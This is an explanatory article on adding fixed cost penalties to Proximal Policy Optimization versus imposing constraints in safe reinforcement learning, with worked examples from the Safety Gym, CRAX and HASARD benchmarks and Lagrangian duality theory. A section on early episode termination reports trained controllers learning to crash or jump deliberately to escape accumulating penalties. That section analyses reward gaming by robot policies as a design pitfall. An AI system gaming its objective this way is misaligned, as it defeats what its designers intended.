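# Proximal Policy Optimization with cost penalties in safety-critical control

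## What are PPO and a safety constraint?

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is an algorithm for reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behavior by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) as a simpler replacement for an earlier method, trust region policy optimization (TRPO). PPO is now one of the most widely used reinforcement learning algorithms, and engineers often use it to train neural networks that control robots and other machines.

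The reward describes the task, but it may not cover what a machine must avoid while doing it, such as striking a person or damaging a power grid. A designer can add a penalty for unsafe events by subtracting it from the reward, which leaves PPO itself unchanged, or can state safety as a constraint, a separate limit that the trained controller must satisfy. How far the penalty can replace the constraint depends on the kind of constraint, since researchers use the word for several quite different guarantees.

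### How PPO trains a controller

For example, a small wheeled robot might drive across a flat floor to a goal marked by a circle. Each time the robot enters the circle, the goal moves to a new random spot, until the episode (one timed run) ends. Other circles mark hazard zones. These are only areas on the floor, so nothing physically stops the robot from crossing them.

The controller is a neural network called the policy. At each time step, it takes in the robot's sensor readings and outputs a probability distribution over motor commands, from which the software draws one. For robots, Schulman and colleagues used a bell curve centered on the network's output. The random variation around the center lets training find commands that work better than the one at the center.

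The robot earns reward for moving towards the goal and a bonus for reaching it. The sum of rewards over an episode is the return, and PPO adjusts the policy to raise the average return. If the reward doesn't account for hazards, PPO doesn't train the policy to avoid them. In *CRAX*, a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) plotted the path of a simulated robot trained this way. The robot cut straight through the hazards on its way from goal to goal.

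A return alone is a poor guide to which actions were good ones. If an episode went well, the cause may have been a clever left turn or merely a lucky starting position. PPO therefore trains a second network, the critic, to predict the future reward from any given state. Comparing what happened with what the critic predicted gives the advantage of an action:

Aₜ = rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·rₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ·V(sₜ₊ₙ) − V(sₜ)

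Here rₜ is the reward at step t, V(sₜ) is the critic's prediction for the state sₜ at that step, n is the number of steps left in the recorded stretch, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that makes near rewards count more than distant ones. Suppose the critic predicts 10 units of future reward from the robot's current state, the robot turns left, and the rewards that follow come to 12. The advantage of turning left is then +2, so training should make that turn more likely in that situation. If the advantage were negative, training should make the turn less likely.

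The difficulty is deciding how much to change each action's probability. Advantages are estimated for the policy that collected the data, so they are slightly out of date after one adjustment to the network. Older policy-gradient methods took a single step per batch of data and then collected more. Taking several steps on the same batch requires much less driving, but Schulman and colleagues found that without a safeguard it often produced destructively large updates.

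Their safeguard works on the ratio between the new and old probabilities of each recorded action:

wₜ = π_new(aₜ given sₜ) / π_old(aₜ given sₜ)

where aₜ is the command the robot actually executed, π_old is the policy that collected the batch and π_new is the policy in training. The ratio starts at 1. PPO then maximizes

L = average over t of min( wₜ·Aₜ , clip(wₜ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·Aₜ )

The clip function returns wₜ unchanged if it lies between 1−ε and 1+ε, and otherwise returns the nearer bound. Schulman and colleagues suggested ε = 0.2, which gives bounds of 0.8 and 1.2.

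Suppose training has raised the ratio for the left turn, which has advantage +2, to 1.5. The unclipped product is 3.0 and the clipped product is 2.4, so the minimum is 2.4, and it stays at 2.4 however far the ratio rises above 1.2. Making the turn more likely no longer increases the objective, so that sample stops affecting the network's update. The same happens for an action with advantage −2 once its ratio falls below 0.8. But if an update has made that bad action 1.5 times as likely, the products are −3.0 and −2.4. The minimum is the unclipped −3.0, so the sample still contributes a gradient that lowers the action's probability. *KLip-PPO* (2026) calls this asymmetry a "one-sided trust region".

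In practice, the software runs many copies of the robot in parallel for a fixed number of steps and computes the advantages. It then makes several passes over the batch in small portions, discards the data and starts again with the updated policy. This works much better with clipping. Schulman and colleagues compared variants on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three seeds (random starting points for a training run) on each, and scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. With no safeguard, the average was −0.39, below random, because performance collapsed on one task.

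Schulman and colleagues also tried an alternative, a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Subtracting a multiple of it from the objective discourages large changes to the policy. The best fixed multiple scored 0.72 and the best self-adjusting one 0.74. They noted that it is hard to choose a single multiple that works across different problems, or even throughout training on one problem. So the choice between a penalty and a constraint arose in PPO over step size before anyone raised it there over safety.

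Clipping removes the incentive for large policy updates but does not bound their size. The policy can still drift on actions that do not appear in the batch, a problem that *Entropy Ratio Clipping as a Soft Global Constraint for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses. To limit this drift, many implementations also measure the KL divergence during the passes over a batch and stop early once it exceeds a threshold, as described in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026).

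PPO limits how much the policy changes in each update, but this does not keep the robot out of hazard zones. If going deeper into them increases the reward, a long run of small updates can take the robot steadily further in.

### Adding a constraint

To say anything about hazards, the designer needs a second signal. Let the cost cₜ be 1 whenever the robot is inside a hazard zone at step t and 0 otherwise. A control problem with a reward to maximize and one or more costs to keep under limits is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a formalism whose standard reference is a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. With a single cost it reads:

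maximize E[ Σ rₜ ] subject to E[ Σ cₜ ] ≤ d

E is the average over episodes, which vary with the starting layout, the policy's random draws and the robot's surroundings. The sums run over the steps of one episode, and d is the cost limit. Some versions discount later costs the same way as later rewards.

In this formulation, costs below the limit don't count against a policy. If d is 25, a policy that averages 24 hazard steps per episode is as acceptable as one that averages 3, and the one with the higher return is preferred. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed the CMDP as the standard formalism for safety in reinforcement learning, partly because of this feature. They argued that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, past which reducing the cost further no longer makes the system meaningfully safer.

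Many readers will expect a stronger promise from the word "constraint" than a limit on an average. Three requirements go by that name.

| Requirement | In symbols | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Average-cost constraint | E[ Σ cₜ ] ≤ d | Single episodes of any cost, provided the mean stays at or under d |
| Bound on the share of unsafe episodes | P(no unsafe step in the whole episode) ≥ 1 − δ | Unsafe episodes up to a fraction δ, however bad each one is |
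| Hard constraint | cₜ = 0 at every step of every episode | No unsafe step, as long as the stated assumptions about the machine hold |

A policy can meet either of the first two constraints while violating the other. Suppose each episode lasts 1,000 steps. If the robot clips the edge of a hazard for 20 steps in every episode, it meets an average cost limit of 25 but never completes a clean episode. If it instead avoids hazards in 96 of 100 episodes and sits stuck in one for all 1,000 steps of the other four, it meets a rule that 95 percent of episodes be clean, but its average cost is 40. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) states that the two formulations are not equivalent, although a suitably chosen cost can make the first imply the second.

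The probability of at least one unsafe step in an episode is at most the expected number of unsafe steps, and this determines how strict the limit has to be. An average limit of 0.01 unsafe steps per episode guarantees that at least 99 percent of episodes have no unsafe steps. A limit of 25 gives no such guarantee, because a probability is never more than 1 anyway.

A limit on average damage can also allow damage to vary widely between episodes. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) contains a toy problem in which each move to the left brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, and a move to the right ends the episode. If damage may never exceed 5, the best policy always goes left five times and then right. If damage may average 5, an optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 at each turn. Both policies earn the same average reward, but the 5/6 probability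 works out to no damage in about 17 percent of episodes and more than double the permitted average in about 13 percent.

The middle requirement also needs care, because a given probability of safety per step is a much weaker guarantee than the same probability per episode. If the steps were independent, a controller that is safe at each step with probability 99.9 percent would get through 1,000 steps without an incident only 37 percent of the time.

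*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) ranks these requirements on three levels. Hard constraints are the strongest, followed by probabilistic constraints. The weakest level, where the method only encourages safety, includes both penalties added to the objective and limits on expected cost. Comparing a fixed penalty with an average-cost constraint therefore compares two methods from the weakest level. The comparison may show which is better at keeping an average within a limit, but an engineer would learn little from it about a machine that must never enter the hazard zone.

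*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common formulations. One of them, used in *Saute RL* (2022), caps the total cost of each episode with probability 1. This is stricter than limiting the average, but it still permits some unsafe steps as long as the episode's total cost stays within the cap.

Most research nonetheless works with averages, for practical reasons. Expected cost has the same mathematical form as expected return, as Wachi and colleagues point out, so the same methods can estimate both. A second critic predicts future cost, and the algorithm computes cost advantages just as it computes reward advantages. It learns from experience and needs no model of the robot or its surroundings. Whole-episode probabilities are much harder to optimize directly, and most of the earlier work that Wachi and colleagues reviewed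 used approximations or extra assumptions. Hard constraints require an accurate model and often make the controller more cautious, according to *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025). A common way to enforce them is a safety filter, which checks each proposed action and replaces it if it could lead to an unsafe state.

Tomilin and colleagues describe a bound on expected cumulative cost as the most common experimental setting in the field, and they tested no other kind of constraint. A method listed as "safe" in a benchmark table has usually kept its average cumulative cost below a set limit.

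### Safety Gym and what it measures

Much of this practice goes back to Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments that Ray and colleagues released with their 2019 proposal. The wheeled robot among the hazard circles comes from Safety Gym. Its three robots are Point, which turns and drives on a plane; Car, which has two independently driven wheels; and Doggo, which walks on four legs and has twelve joint controls. Each robot may have to reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons, or push a box to a series of goals. The floor may contain hazard zones, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons, and moving objects called gremlins. Each combination of robot and task has versions with no, some, or many unsafe elements, which makes 18 environments with a safety problem and 9 without. The layout changes at random at the start of each episode, so memorizing a route doesn't help.

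At each step the cost is 1 if the robot does anything unsafe and 0 otherwise. Driving across a hazard circle costs the same as hitting a gremlin, and doing both at once still costs 1, so the total cost measures how often the robot is unsafe but not how badly. Every episode lasts 1,000 steps. Ray and colleagues set the limit d at 25 in all their experiments, which allows unsafe behavior in 2.5 percent of steps on average. They describe such a limit as a setting for the human designer to choose, but seven years later Tomilin and colleagues still call a policy safe when its average episode cost stays below 25.

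The same cost limit can represent different amounts of danger. In several CRAX tasks, the cost grows with the size of the violation, such as how far a walking robot rises above a height limit, so 25 units of cost there do not mean 25 unsafe steps. The formal definition in CRAX also requires the limit to hold from every starting state, while the published scores are averages over 128 test episodes. A policy could therefore pass the test and still be reliably unsafe from a few starting positions.

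Ray and colleagues recorded three quantities for each training run:

- the average return per episode;
- the average cost per episode, which they compare with d;
- the cost rate, meaning all the cost from the whole of training divided by the total number of steps.

To combine results across environments, they divided each figure by the result for ordinary PPO, which ignores cost. A return of 1 therefore matches unconstrained PPO. They measured constraint violation as only the cost above the limit, so 0 means the policy met the limit and 1 means it exceeded it by as much as PPO did. They ranked every policy that broke the limit below every policy that met it, regardless of return.

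The cost rate is included because a very unsafe training run can still produce a safe final policy. Suppose the robot averages 60 hazard steps per 1,000-step episode in the first half of training and 20 in the second. The final policy meets the limit of 25, but the average over the whole run is 40, a cost rate of 0.04. Keeping to the limit on average throughout training would give a rate of 0.025. The excess does no harm in a simulator, but Ray and colleagues expected more training to move onto real machines, where each unsafe step can break something or hurt someone. Even a rate of 0.025 would be lenient there, since it would mean 250,000 unsafe steps over the 10 million for which they trained the two wheeled robots.

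They conceded that the measure misses some differences between runs. A run whose cost swings wildly can have the same rate as a steady one, and a very long run can hide very high costs at the start. No choice of penalty can remove all unsafe events from training, because PPO learns only from what its current policy has just done. Ray and colleagues noted that algorithms of this type must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them.

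There are also few theoretical guarantees of safety during training. A survey by Wachi and colleagues lists no proof of safety, either during training or after convergence, for PPO-Lagrangian, the variant of PPO that adjusts its penalty weight as it learns. Mestres and colleagues have since proved a bound for a different update rule that can use PPO-style estimates. If the first policy is safe, then with high probability every later policy exceeds the limit by no more than the bias in those estimates plus an error that shrinks as the number of episodes per update grows. They used the rule to train controllers for a humanoid and a small drone, but they acknowledge that the version they ran does not meet all the assumptions of the proof.

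## How is a cost penalty added to PPO?

Fixed-penalty PPO is ordinary PPO trained on an altered reward. At every step the software computes

r̃ₜ = rₜ − β·cₜ

where the penalty weight β is a number that the designer picks before training and then leaves alone. It works as an exchange rate: at β = 0.5, avoiding two unsafe steps is worth one unit of reward. Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025), in *HASARD*, a benchmark of hazardous tasks in the video game Doom, call the method PPOCost, and the CRAX benchmark uses the same name. Both benchmarks set β to 1 in their main comparisons, a value that the HASARD team chose arbitrarily by their own account.

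### One training iteration

Each iteration starts by collecting data, as in ordinary PPO, but the software records a cost as well as a reward at each step. These recordings often cover only a short part of an episode. In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues ran 2,048 copies of the environment in parallel and recorded 8 steps at a time, although most of their episodes last 1,000 or 2,000 steps.

The software then subtracts the penalty from the reward. If the robot earns 0.3 for progress towards the goal while inside a hazard, and β is 0.5, the penalized reward for that step is −0.2. The rest of the algorithm uses only the penalized reward.

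Next come the advantages. Most current implementations use a refinement of the formula in the previous section, called generalized advantage estimation:

δₜ = r̃ₜ + γ·V(sₜ₊₁)·(1 − endₜ) − V(sₜ)

Aₜ = δₜ + (γμ)·δₜ₊₁ + (γμ)²·δₜ₊₂ + …

V is the critic's prediction of future penalized reward, and δₜ measures how much better or worse one step went than the critic predicted. The flag endₜ is 1 if the episode ended at step t and 0 otherwise. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026), which covers a controller for a pipeline-following underwater vehicle, includes this flag explicitly. The factor μ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the estimate relies on recorded rewards rather than on the critic. At μ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and the estimate reduces to the earlier formula. CRAX uses μ = 0.95 and γ = 0.99.

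The robot learns to avoid hazards in advance largely through the critic. In an 8-step recording, a hazard 50 steps ahead can affect the advantage only through V. Once the critic predicts low values for states that tend to lead into hazards, an action that takes the robot into such a state gets a negative δ well before any cost occurs. Early in training, the critic does not yet predict these low values, so the penalty mainly discourages the last few actions before the hazard.

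The policy update is the same clipped update as in ordinary PPO, except that Aₜ is computed from penalized rewards. CRAX splits each batch into 32 minibatches and makes six passes over the batch. The critic's update reduces the squared difference between V(sₜ) and the target Aₜ + V(sₜ). Both updates usually happen in the same inner loop, as in the outline of a PPO iteration in *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024).

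This procedure doesn't use the cost limit d, so a designer who wants to check the limit has to record reward and cost separately and compare the cost with d afterwards. The penalized return can't show whether the limit was met. At β = 1, an episode with 60 units of reward and 20 of cost has the same penalized return, 40, as one with 45 of reward and 5 of cost. For the same reason, the HASARD training curves show the original reward, before the deduction.

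### In the reward or in the advantage

The designer can instead leave the reward alone, train a separate cost critic and combine the reward and cost advantages:

A = A_r − β·A_c

A_r is how much more reward the action brought than the policy's average action in that state, and A_c is how much more cost. The PPO update then uses A as before.

With exact critics and the same discount factor for reward and cost, the two versions are identical. The expected value of a difference is the difference of the expected values, so an exact critic for penalized reward satisfies V = V_r − β·V_c in every state. Substituting this into the formula for δ gives

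δ = (r − βc) + γ(V_r′ − βV_c′) − (V_r − βV_c) = δ_r − β·δ_c

where the prime marks the next state. The advantage is a weighted sum of δ terms with the same weights in both versions, so A = A_r − β·A_c follows.

Trained critics are never exact, and the errors of a single critic differ from the combined errors of two. The mismatch is D(s) = V(s) − [V_r(s) − β·V_c(s)]. For a recording with n steps left and μ = 1, the single-critic and two-critic advantages differ by γⁿ·D(sₜ₊ₙ) − D(sₜ). The second term is the same whatever action the policy takes at step t, so it adds noise without favoring any action on average. The first term depends on where the robot ended up and can favor some actions over others. Its factor γⁿ shrinks as n grows, but is still 0.92 when n = 8 and γ = 0.99.

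A large β makes the single critic's prediction problem harder. At β = 20, an error of half a unit in predicted future cost becomes an error of 10 units in penalized reward, and the squared-error loss may then put little weight on small differences in task reward. Separate critics let reward and cost be predicted independently, but the policy update is still noisy because the combined advantage multiplies any error in A_c by β.

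Separate critics also help when β changes. A single critic learns values for one weight, so its predictions are wrong after a change until it relearns them. V_r and V_c don't depend on β and stay valid, which suits methods that adjust the weight during training. Such methods can still work without separate critics. ICLR Blogposts' *Adaptive Reward Penalty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a PPO implementation that uses a penalized reward with an adaptive weight. The second critic also gives the designer a running prediction of cost alone, but it is another network to train. In CRAX, it is as large as the reward critic.

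Two implementation details can break the equivalence even with perfect critics. Separate critics allow different discount factors for reward and cost, which a single critic cannot reproduce. Implementations may also rescale the two signals separately. If the software divides A_r by 2 and A_c by 0.5, a nominal cost weight of 1 acts like a weight of 4. Safe Policy Optimization's *Lagrangian Methods* lists reward and cost normalization among the settings that noticeably affect performance.

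CRAX tests a fixed-penalty method, which puts the cost in the reward, and PPO-Lagrangian, which uses a cost critic and also changes the penalty weight during training. Either difference could explain a gap between their scores, so the results can't show whether it is better to put the cost in the reward or use a cost critic.

### What clipping does to a penalized action

Suppose the robot cuts across the corner of a hazard. The shortcut brings 2 units more reward than the policy's average action (A_r = 2) and 1.5 units more cost (A_c = 1.5). Earlier passes over the same batch have made this action 1.3 times as likely as when the robot executed it. With ε = 0.2, the upper clipping bound is 1.2.

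| β | Combined advantage | 1.3 × advantage | 1.2 × advantage | Smaller of the two | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 (clipped) | No further push |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.6 | 0.6 (clipped) | No further push |
| 2 | −1 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 (unclipped) | Makes the shortcut less likely |

At β = 1, the shortcut gains 2 units and incurs a penalty of 1.5, so it still looks worthwhile. But the ratio has already passed 1.2, so the sample no longer affects the policy update. At β = 2, the penalty rises to 3 and exceeds the gain, so PPO uses the unclipped value and the update lowers the probability of the shortcut.

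The combined advantage changes sign at β = 2/1.5, or about 1.33. For any smaller β, this sample has no effect on the update when the ratio is 1.3. The penalty does matter earlier in the same batch, while the ratio is still within the clipping bounds. The sample's push on the policy is then proportional to the combined advantage, so at β = 1 it is a quarter as strong as with no penalty. A moderate penalty can therefore slow the policy's shift toward an unsafe action without reversing it.

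Clipping also limits how fast a large penalty can change the policy. However large β is, the sample stops contributing to the gradient once the shortcut's probability has fallen to 0.8 times its old value. If each of ten successive batches contained such a sample and reduced the probability to exactly 0.8 times its previous value, about 11 percent of the original probability would remain, and the robot would still sometimes take the shortcut during those batches.

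### What the robot pays for

The formula r − βc does not specify what counts as cost. The simplest choice is a fixed cost for every unsafe time step. CRAX uses this in its speed-limit task, where the robot incurs the cost whenever it exceeds the limit. It also uses fixed costs in a task where a six-legged robot must keep certain feet off the ground, adding a separate cost for each of those feet that touches it.

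A second design makes the charge grow with the severity of the violation. In the CRAX navigation tasks, the cost inside a pass-through circular hazard rises in a straight line from zero at the rim to its maximum at the center. A walking task squares this quantity, so that grazing a zone costs far less than stepping into the middle of it. The difference is large even for a simple wheeled robot. Suppose it needs 10 steps to cross a hazard through the center, and 6 steps on a straight path that passes the center at 0.8 times the radius. With the maximum charge set to 1, the totals come to roughly:

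| Cost per step | Through the center | Near the edge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 anywhere inside | 10 | 6 |
| 1 − distance/radius | 5 | 0.8 |
| (1 − distance/radius)² | 3.3 | 0.1 |

A β that works for the flat penalty is too weak for the squared one, which is almost zero at the hazard's edge. A small penalty there may be right for a zone that gets hotter toward its center, but it would be wrong for a fragile vase, which breaks at a touch. The flat penalty encourages the robot to spend less time in the hazard but not to stay away from its center.

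When a cost covers several kinds of harm, the designer also has to set their relative weights. In a HASARD task about exploding barrels, killing a bystander adds 1 to the cost and each health point the player loses adds 0.04, so one bystander counts as much as 25 health points. Changing β scales both terms equally, so their ratio stays the same.

The designer can also apply a single penalty at the moment of failure. The CRAX walking task does this when the robot falls, in addition to penalizing steps into hazards. A single large penalty suits an event that happens once and can't be undone, but PPO has to attribute it to the action that caused it. The two-legged robot in that task acts every 0.008 seconds, so a stumble half a second before the fall happens about 62 steps earlier. Over that many steps, discounting at 0.99 per step reduces the penalty to 54 percent of its size. The extra decay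 from μ leaves only about 2 percent of it in the direct sum of δ terms, and the rest has to come through the critic's predictions.

### Ending the episode as a penalty

Many simulators end the episode when the robot fails, which acts as a penalty even if the designer never sets one. The end flag removes the term γ·V(sₜ₊₁) from the formula for δ, so the robot loses the future reward that the critic predicted. If that prediction was 40 and γ = 0.99, ending the episode has the same effect as a penalty of 39.6.

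If the critic predicted −40, the same rule gives the robot 39.6 units for failing. Expected future reward can be negative because the task penalizes time or energy use, or because of a safety penalty. Suppose a half-trained robot earns 0.2 units of reward per step and spends half its steps in hazards. At γ = 0.99, a constant amount per step has a discounted sum of about 100 times that amount over a long future. A crash ends the episode and incurs a one-time cost of 10.

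With β = 0.25, continuing is worth 100 × (0.2 − 0.125) = 7.5, and crashing is worth −2.5. With β = 1, continuing is worth 100 × (0.2 − 0.5) = −30, and crashing is worth −10. The two options are equal at β = 0.5, and above that PPO trains the robot to crash. A better policy might avoid the hazards and earn a positive return, but the critic predicts the current policy's return.

One remedy is a larger penalty for the failure itself, big enough to exceed the future losses the robot avoids by crashing. Another is a survival bonus, a constant reward for each step in which the robot stays upright. CRAX includes one in several walking tasks. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 per step has a discounted total of up to about 100, which is usually enough to make falling unattractive, but it also rewards the robot for standing still.

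Ending an episode early also distorts the measured cost. If each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost, a robot that crashes at step 10 can accumulate at most 10, well below a limit of 25 per episode. Unless the crash itself adds a large cost, a policy that fails almost immediately can satisfy the limit.

HASARD has versions of its six tasks in which a violation ends the episode or causes a severe setback in the game. One task is to descend a cave without long falls. Ordinary PPO and fixed-penalty PPO both jumped, took the damage and ended the episode, with average rewards of 38 and 37 and a cost of 10. PPO-Lagrangian climbed down carefully and earned 194 with a cost of 0.65. Fixed-penalty PPO did badly even on its own objective of reward minus cost, scoring 27 when the careful descent would have scored about 194. A likely reason is that ending the episode forfeits only the future reward predicted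 for the current policy. A policy that has always jumped has never collected the reward further down, so its critic predicts little reward to forfeit.

In several other tasks, the same change made fixed-penalty PPO too cautious. Its reward fell from 28.2 to 0.01 when the task was to collect health items among poisonous ones, and from 68.7 to 0.5 when it was to hit targets near bystanders. Tomilin and colleagues attribute this to a penalty so severe that it discouraged exploration. The stricter versions can combine heavier costs with ending episodes early, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

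An agent can also learn caution from lost reward alone, without a cost signal. In the strict version of a HASARD task about carrying weapons to a delivery zone, an overloaded player drops everything. Ordinary PPO learned to leave the heavier weapons behind.

### How a safety penalty differs from reward shaping

Designers also add terms to a reward for a different purpose, to help a robot learn the original task faster. This practice is called reward shaping. Its best-known form, potential-based shaping, comes from a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state and adds

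Fₜ = γ·Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)

to the reward at each step. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted sum of these terms collapses to γᵀ·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), because each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential is zero at the end of the episode, only −Φ(s₀) remains. That amount depends on where the robot started and not on what it did, so every policy's return shifts equally and the best policy stays the best. A potential that stays fixed over time is enough for this guarantee, according to Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*.

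Suppose a designer tries to discourage hazards by setting the potential to −5 inside them and 0 outside. At γ = 0.99, the shaping reward is −4.95 when the robot enters a hazard, +0.05 for each step it stays there and +5 when it leaves. After discounting, these rewards sum to exactly zero, so a shortcut through a hazard that was optimal without shaping is still optimal, although the shaping may steer early training away from hazards.

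A safety penalty must not be offset by later reward. Suppose a shortcut earns 3 more units of reward than a detour but takes 10 steps through a hazard. A penalty of β per step lowers the shortcut's return by 10β without discounting, and the robot never recovers that loss. When β exceeds 0.3, the detour becomes the better route, so the penalty changes the optimal policy, as the designer intended.

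The two kinds of term can look alike in code. In its goal task, CRAX rewards the robot for each reduction in its distance to the goal. This reward is close to a potential-based term and mainly helps the robot find its way. A designer might copy the pattern for safety, penalizing the robot for moving towards a hazard and rewarding it for moving away. Over a complete pass by the hazard, the rewards would largely cancel the penalties, leaving the robot little lasting reason to keep its distance.

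## Can a fixed penalty do the work of a constraint?

A large enough penalty can make a shortcut through a hazard score worse than avoiding the hazard, even if the shortcut earns more reward. A constraint sets a more specific goal, which is to find the policy with the highest return among those whose average cost is at most d. A designer who uses a fixed penalty hopes that some value of β leads to that policy. Constrained optimization theory uses an expression called the Lagrangian to show when such a value exists.

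### The multiplier as a price

Let R(π) be the average return of a policy π and C(π) its average cost. The Lagrangian charges for cost above the limit at a rate λ, the Lagrange multiplier:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ·(C(π) − d)

The constrained problem is then the same as

max over π of [ min over λ ≥ 0 of L(π, λ) ]

One can read this as a game in which an adversary sets λ after seeing the policy. If the cost is above d, the adversary can lower the value without bound by increasing λ. If the cost is below d, a positive λ would raise the value, so the adversary sets λ to zero, leaving only the return. The designer's best choice is therefore the policy with the highest return among those that meet the limit.

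Reversing the order gives the dual problem:

min over λ ≥ 0 of [ max over π of L(π, λ) ]

The dual problem fixes λ first and then maximizes over policies. For a given λ, the term λ·d is the same for every policy, so the inner maximization has the same solutions as maximizing R(π) − λ·C(π). Fixed-penalty PPO with β = λ has this same objective, provided reward and cost use the same discounting. Solving the dual problem therefore amounts to searching over penalty weights.

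The multiplier that solves the dual problem, λ*, is the amount of reward the best policy gains per unit increase in the cost limit. If raising the limit from 25 to 26 would raise the best policy's reward by 0.5, λ* is 0.5. If the best policy stays below the limit anyway, λ* is zero.

A constrained problem and its dual can have different values, and the difference is called the duality gap. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved that the gap is zero in constrained reinforcement learning if rewards and costs are bounded, some policy meets the limit with room to spare (Slater's condition), and the maximization is over all policies, including those that choose actions at random.

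Optimization problems with a non-concave objective often have a duality gap, and average return is not a concave function of the policy. The proof that there is no gap here describes each policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted. Return and cost are both linear in these frequencies, and any weighted average of two policies' frequencies is achieved by some third policy. The best achievable return is therefore a concave function of the cost limit, which is enough to rule out a gap.

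PPO searches only over policies that its network can represent. If the network can match any policy's action probabilities in every state to within a total error ε, Paternain and colleagues bound the resulting gap by a constant times ε/(1−γ), which is the constant times 100ε at γ = 0.99. They concede that most networks in use don't meet this condition, because they output only the mean of a distribution and sometimes its variance. For example, a bell curve over steering commands can't put half its probability on hard left and half on hard right. A curve that treated the two sides equally would be centered on straight ahead, where the hazard may be.

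Even a duality gap of zero means only that the best constrained return equals the value of the dual problem. A policy trained with β = λ* may still exceed the limit.

### Three behaviors and one weight

Suppose the wheeled robot can behave in only three ways, the cost limit is 25, and each behavior's return and cost stay the same from episode to episode. The last three columns give return minus β times cost.

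| Behavior | Return | Cost | β = 0.3 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10 | 5 | 8.5 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Medium | 18 | 25 | 10.5 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Bold | 30 | 45 | 16.5 | 7.5 | −1.5 |

The bold policy scores highest at any β below 0.5, and the cautious policy scores highest at any β above 0.5. The medium policy meets the limit exactly, but it never scores highest because it beats bold only when β is above 0.6 and beats cautious only when β is below 0.4.

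Medium isn't the best policy under an average-cost constraint either. A robot that is cautious in half its episodes and bold in the other half earns an average return of 20 at an average cost of 25. The dual problem also gives 20, because the best penalized return at λ = 0.5 is 7.5 and adding back λ·d contributes 12.5. The duality gap is therefore zero, as the theorem requires. If the robot had to stick to one behavior, the best permitted return would be medium's 18, leaving a gap of 2.

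At β = 0.5, every mixture of cautious and bold has the same penalized return. The even split scores 7.5, but so does being bold in every episode, at a cost of 45, so PPO has no reason to prefer one over the other. The best policy costs 45 if β is slightly lower and 5 if it is slightly higher, so no weight makes a policy that costs 25 uniquely optimal.

If every episode must stay within 25, medium becomes the best choice, because the mixture exceeds that limit in half of its episodes. A steep enough penalty on only the part of each episode's cost above 25 would make medium the top choice, but a penalty proportional to total cost never does.

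The numbers in this example are unfavorable to the penalty because medium earns less than the mixture at the same cost. If medium earned 22 instead of 18, it would score highest at every β between 0.4 and 0.6, and the penalty would have the same effect as the constraint. The penalty also works if the robot can trade reward for cost smoothly, with each further unit of cost adding less reward than the last. Suppose the best return available at average cost C is 6√C. Then R − βC is highest only at C = (3/β)², which is 25 when β = 0.6. A fixed weight fails when the best trade-off between return and cost is a straight line through the limit, because all the policies on that line then tie.

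A designer can still rely on one general fact. Let β₁ be smaller than β₂, and let C₁ and C₂ be the costs of optimal policies at the two weights. Each policy does at least as well as the other at its own weight:

R₁ − β₁C₁ ≥ R₂ − β₁C₂

R₂ − β₂C₂ ≥ R₁ − β₂C₁

Adding the two lines gives (β₂ − β₁)(C₁ − C₂) ≥ 0, so a larger weight never raises the cost of the optimal policy. Where the gap is zero, the best constrained policy is one of the optimal policies at λ*. Every weight above λ* therefore gives an optimal policy that meets the limit. With a single cost, a designer can always choose a large β to be safe, but may lose a lot of return. In the three-behavior example, the robot would earn 10 when 20 was available.

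### Tasks that no fixed weighting solves

Setting large penalties to be safe may not work when there is more than one requirement. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitoring task in which the agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and otherwise as much time as possible at a base between them. From the base it has to move to one of the regions. From a region it can stay or return to the base.

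The solution is to choose between the two available moves with equal probability at every step, so the agent spends a third of its time in each place. If weights w₁ and w₂ replace the two requirements, a step at the base earns 1, a step in region 1 earns w₁, and a step in region 2 earns w₂.

- If both weights are below 1, the agent spends as much time as it can at the base, which is half.
- If w₁ is above 1 and larger than w₂, the agent stays in region 1 forever and neglects region 2. The reverse happens if w₂ is the larger.
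- If both weights equal 1, every step earns the same amount, so every policy is optimal, including the right one.

Raising w₁ to ensure visits to region 1 therefore sacrifices region 2. The right policy is optimal only at weights that make the reward useless for finding it. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the duality gap is zero. The constrained optimum is always among the policies that are optimal at λ*, but others among them may violate the constraints.

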